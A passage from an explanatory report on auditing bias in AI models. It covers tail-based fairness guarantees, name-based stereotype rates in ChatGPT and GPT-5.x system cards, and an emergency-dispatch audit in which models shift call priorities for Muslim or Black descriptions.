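Estimates for larger numbers of people depend on the fitted shape parameter. Monjezi and colleagues treat fits with a negative shape parameter, and therefore an upper limit, as valid for any number of people. The parameter was negative in 62 of 80 fits, one for each group in each of the 40 combinations. It was close to zero in another 14, for which they allowed extrapolation only up to a fixed number of people, from 500 to 10,000. The remaining four fits had heavy tails and supported no guarantee.

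An upper limit isn't always informative. For a negative shape ξ, the limit is the location minus the scale divided by ξ, which gives 0.15 + 0.03/0.08 = 0.53 for white people and 0.28 + 0.08/0.08 = 1.28 for Black people. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the second limit adds no information. Two other fits have shapes of −141 and −347, probably because the largest changes were almost identical, leaving very little variation to fit.

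The method also assumes that people's results are independent and that future applicants resemble those in the data. If a lender starts to serve a new region, the tail estimated from earlier applicants may no longer apply. Estimates for small groups may also depend on artificial records. In some tests on the heart disease data, the researchers added 1,000 artificial records to those of about 100 real men. Finally, the method assumes that a record still describes a plausible person when only race or sex changes.

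To use the method on a language model, an auditor would also need to fit a second tail to reruns and compare the two.

### Stereotypes in ChatGPT's answers

Eloundou and colleagues looked for rare events rather than large numerical differences. They compared answers to the same request for users with female and male names, and used a second language model to judge whether the difference fitted a harmful stereotype. After they subtracted cases where the difference ran against the stereotype, the net rate of harmful stereotypes in 2024 was below 0.1% for randomly chosen chats and higher for requests to write stories.

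Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of data. If 1% of pairs fit a stereotype by chance and another 1% reverse one, an auditor would need about 80,000 pairs for a net rate of 0.1% to be two standard errors from zero.

OpenAI's later tests use harder prompts, which produce more cases. The April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, a report on the model's safety tests, describes more than 600 prompts that OpenAI chose because they often led to biased answers from GPT-4o-mini. The user first gives a typically male or female name, then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o rates the answers. OpenAI considers the prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten:

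| Model | Score on the difficult prompts | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.128 | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.112 | 0.0112 |

The published scores are around 1%, but the prompts and the way users give their names differ from those in 2024, so the scores don't show that stereotypes have become ten times as common. Dividing by ten is also only a rough conversion. The prompts were difficult for GPT-4o-mini, and a newer model may have trouble with different ones.

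The scores don't clearly rank the four models either. If the test counted 600 prompts once each, every score on the difficult prompts would have a standard error of at least 0.012. The difference of 0.024 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would then be less than 1.5 times its own standard error. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of the other two. It was still using the evaluation in July 2026, in the system card for GPT-5.6.

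### Ambiguous emergency calls

The police dispatch audit shows where large differences can be concentrated. Guey and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of emergency calls and had 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, assign each call one of five priority levels. In the religion and race pairs, one version mentioned Islamic dress, a Muslim name or a Black man, and the other gave no such description. In the gender pairs, one person was female in one version and male in the other. Each model rated each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin.

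The irrelevant edits in this audit were ten combinations of opening and closing phrases, such as "Hi, can you hear me?", which the researchers added to both versions of a call. The differences between the ratings for these combinations measure ordinary variation. The significance tests treat all 30 ratings as independent, but each combination appeared three times at temperature 0, so the real margins of error are probably wider.

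The average priority shifted by half a level or more in 34 of the 330 combinations of model, call and language. All 34 involved calls in which the right priority was unclear, such as a report of someone loitering. The mean absolute shift was 0.13 over all calls, but it was 0.207 for these ambiguous calls and 0.015 for violent events in progress, where the models nearly always chose the same level.

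The direction of the shift depended on the call. In English, signs that a man was Muslim raised the average priority by 0.39 levels in a call about a bag he left in a subway station, but lowered it by 0.23 in a call about him loitering near a monument. Claude lowered the priority of the monument call by 1.67 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin. Averaged over the two calls and all models, the shift was only +0.08 in English and −0.02 in Mandarin. The effects partly cancel across calls, but they aren't random, since nine of the 11 models raised the priority of the subway call in English.
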